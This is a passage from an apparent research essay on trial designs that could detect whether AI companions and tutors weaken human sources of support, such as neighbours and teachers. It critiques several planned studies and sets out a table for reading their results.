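*AI companion and the mental health of the elderly* (Huang, Qie and Sun, 2025) describes a trial in rural Jiangsu, China, designed to look for effects on people other than the user. The plan was to give a companion to about 200 older people in some villages for six months, ending in June 2026, and compare them with 200 in villages without one. Choosing the villages by lottery suits the question, but the sample is small. With 20 participants per village and the same correlation of 0.05, the trial could detect only effects of about 0.39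 SD or larger. Its listed outcomes also concern loneliness, health and happiness rather than whether neighbours still call.

The American Economic Association's trial registry lists several school trials. One of them, *It Takes a Village (Plus AI)*, assigns whole mathematics classes to tutoring by people and AI together. Teachers with two or more eligible classes in a grade have at least one in each group. This is a sensible way to keep good teachers from distorting the pupils' results, but any change in a teacher would affect both groups, so comparing them would not show it.

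*Bridging the Gap*, a trial of an AI mathematics tutor in 28 British schools, assigns whole year groups to have the tutor or not for a school year. Every school has both kinds of year group, and mathematics teachers usually teach several years, so the same teacher may have classes with and without the tutor. This makes it hard to measure the tutor's effect on teachers. In the Dominican Republic, *The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning* assigns whole schools to one of three AI platforms or none, and selected teachers in the schools with a platform get to use it. That trial could show whether teachers weaken if the researchers also had them do the same tasks without AI before and after.

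*NUMI*, planned for the 2026–27 school year, is the one study that takes AI away. Half the pupils have an AI tutor in the first term, lose it in the second and get it back in the third. The others start without it and have it from the second term. The second-term comparison is therefore between pupils who have just lost the tutor and pupils who have just gained it, so a gap could come from either change. Adding a third group that got the tutor only in the last term would allow a second-term comparison with pupils who had never used it. The trial would also need separate tests of teachers to show any effect on them.

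### Reading the results

A study with a lottery, enrolled sources and a follow-up after AI use stops could tell the main possibilities apart.

| Result | Time with people while using AI | Source while people use AI | Source after AI use stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mere selection: users do worse in surveys, but the lottery groups don't differ | Same as comparison group | Same | Same |
| Displacement without weakening | Lower | Same | Same |
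| Weakening that reverses | Lower | Less able or willing | Back to the comparison group's level |
| Lasting weakening | Lower | Less able or willing | Still less able or willing, even when people ask as often as before |
| Weakening through the source's own use of AI | Same | Less able without AI | Depends on whether skill returns with practice |

Two results count as the same only if the confidence interval rules out any difference large enough to matter. If the interval runs from no effect to a serious loss, the trial hasn't shown that the source is unharmed.

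Recovery also depends on users going back to the people the AI stood in for. If nobody rings a friend after the chatbot has gone, he may look permanently weaker when he has had no chance to recover. Researchers could address this by holding a second lottery after AI use stops and helping half the former users renew contact, much as relactation programmes help mothers to nurse again.

The follow-up also has to be long enough to show recovery. In the capacity model used earlier for milk, a source that has fallen to 0.80 and is then fully used again recovers to 0.84 after one period, 0.93 after five and 0.98 after ten. A researcher who checked only after the first period would probably conclude that the loss was lasting.
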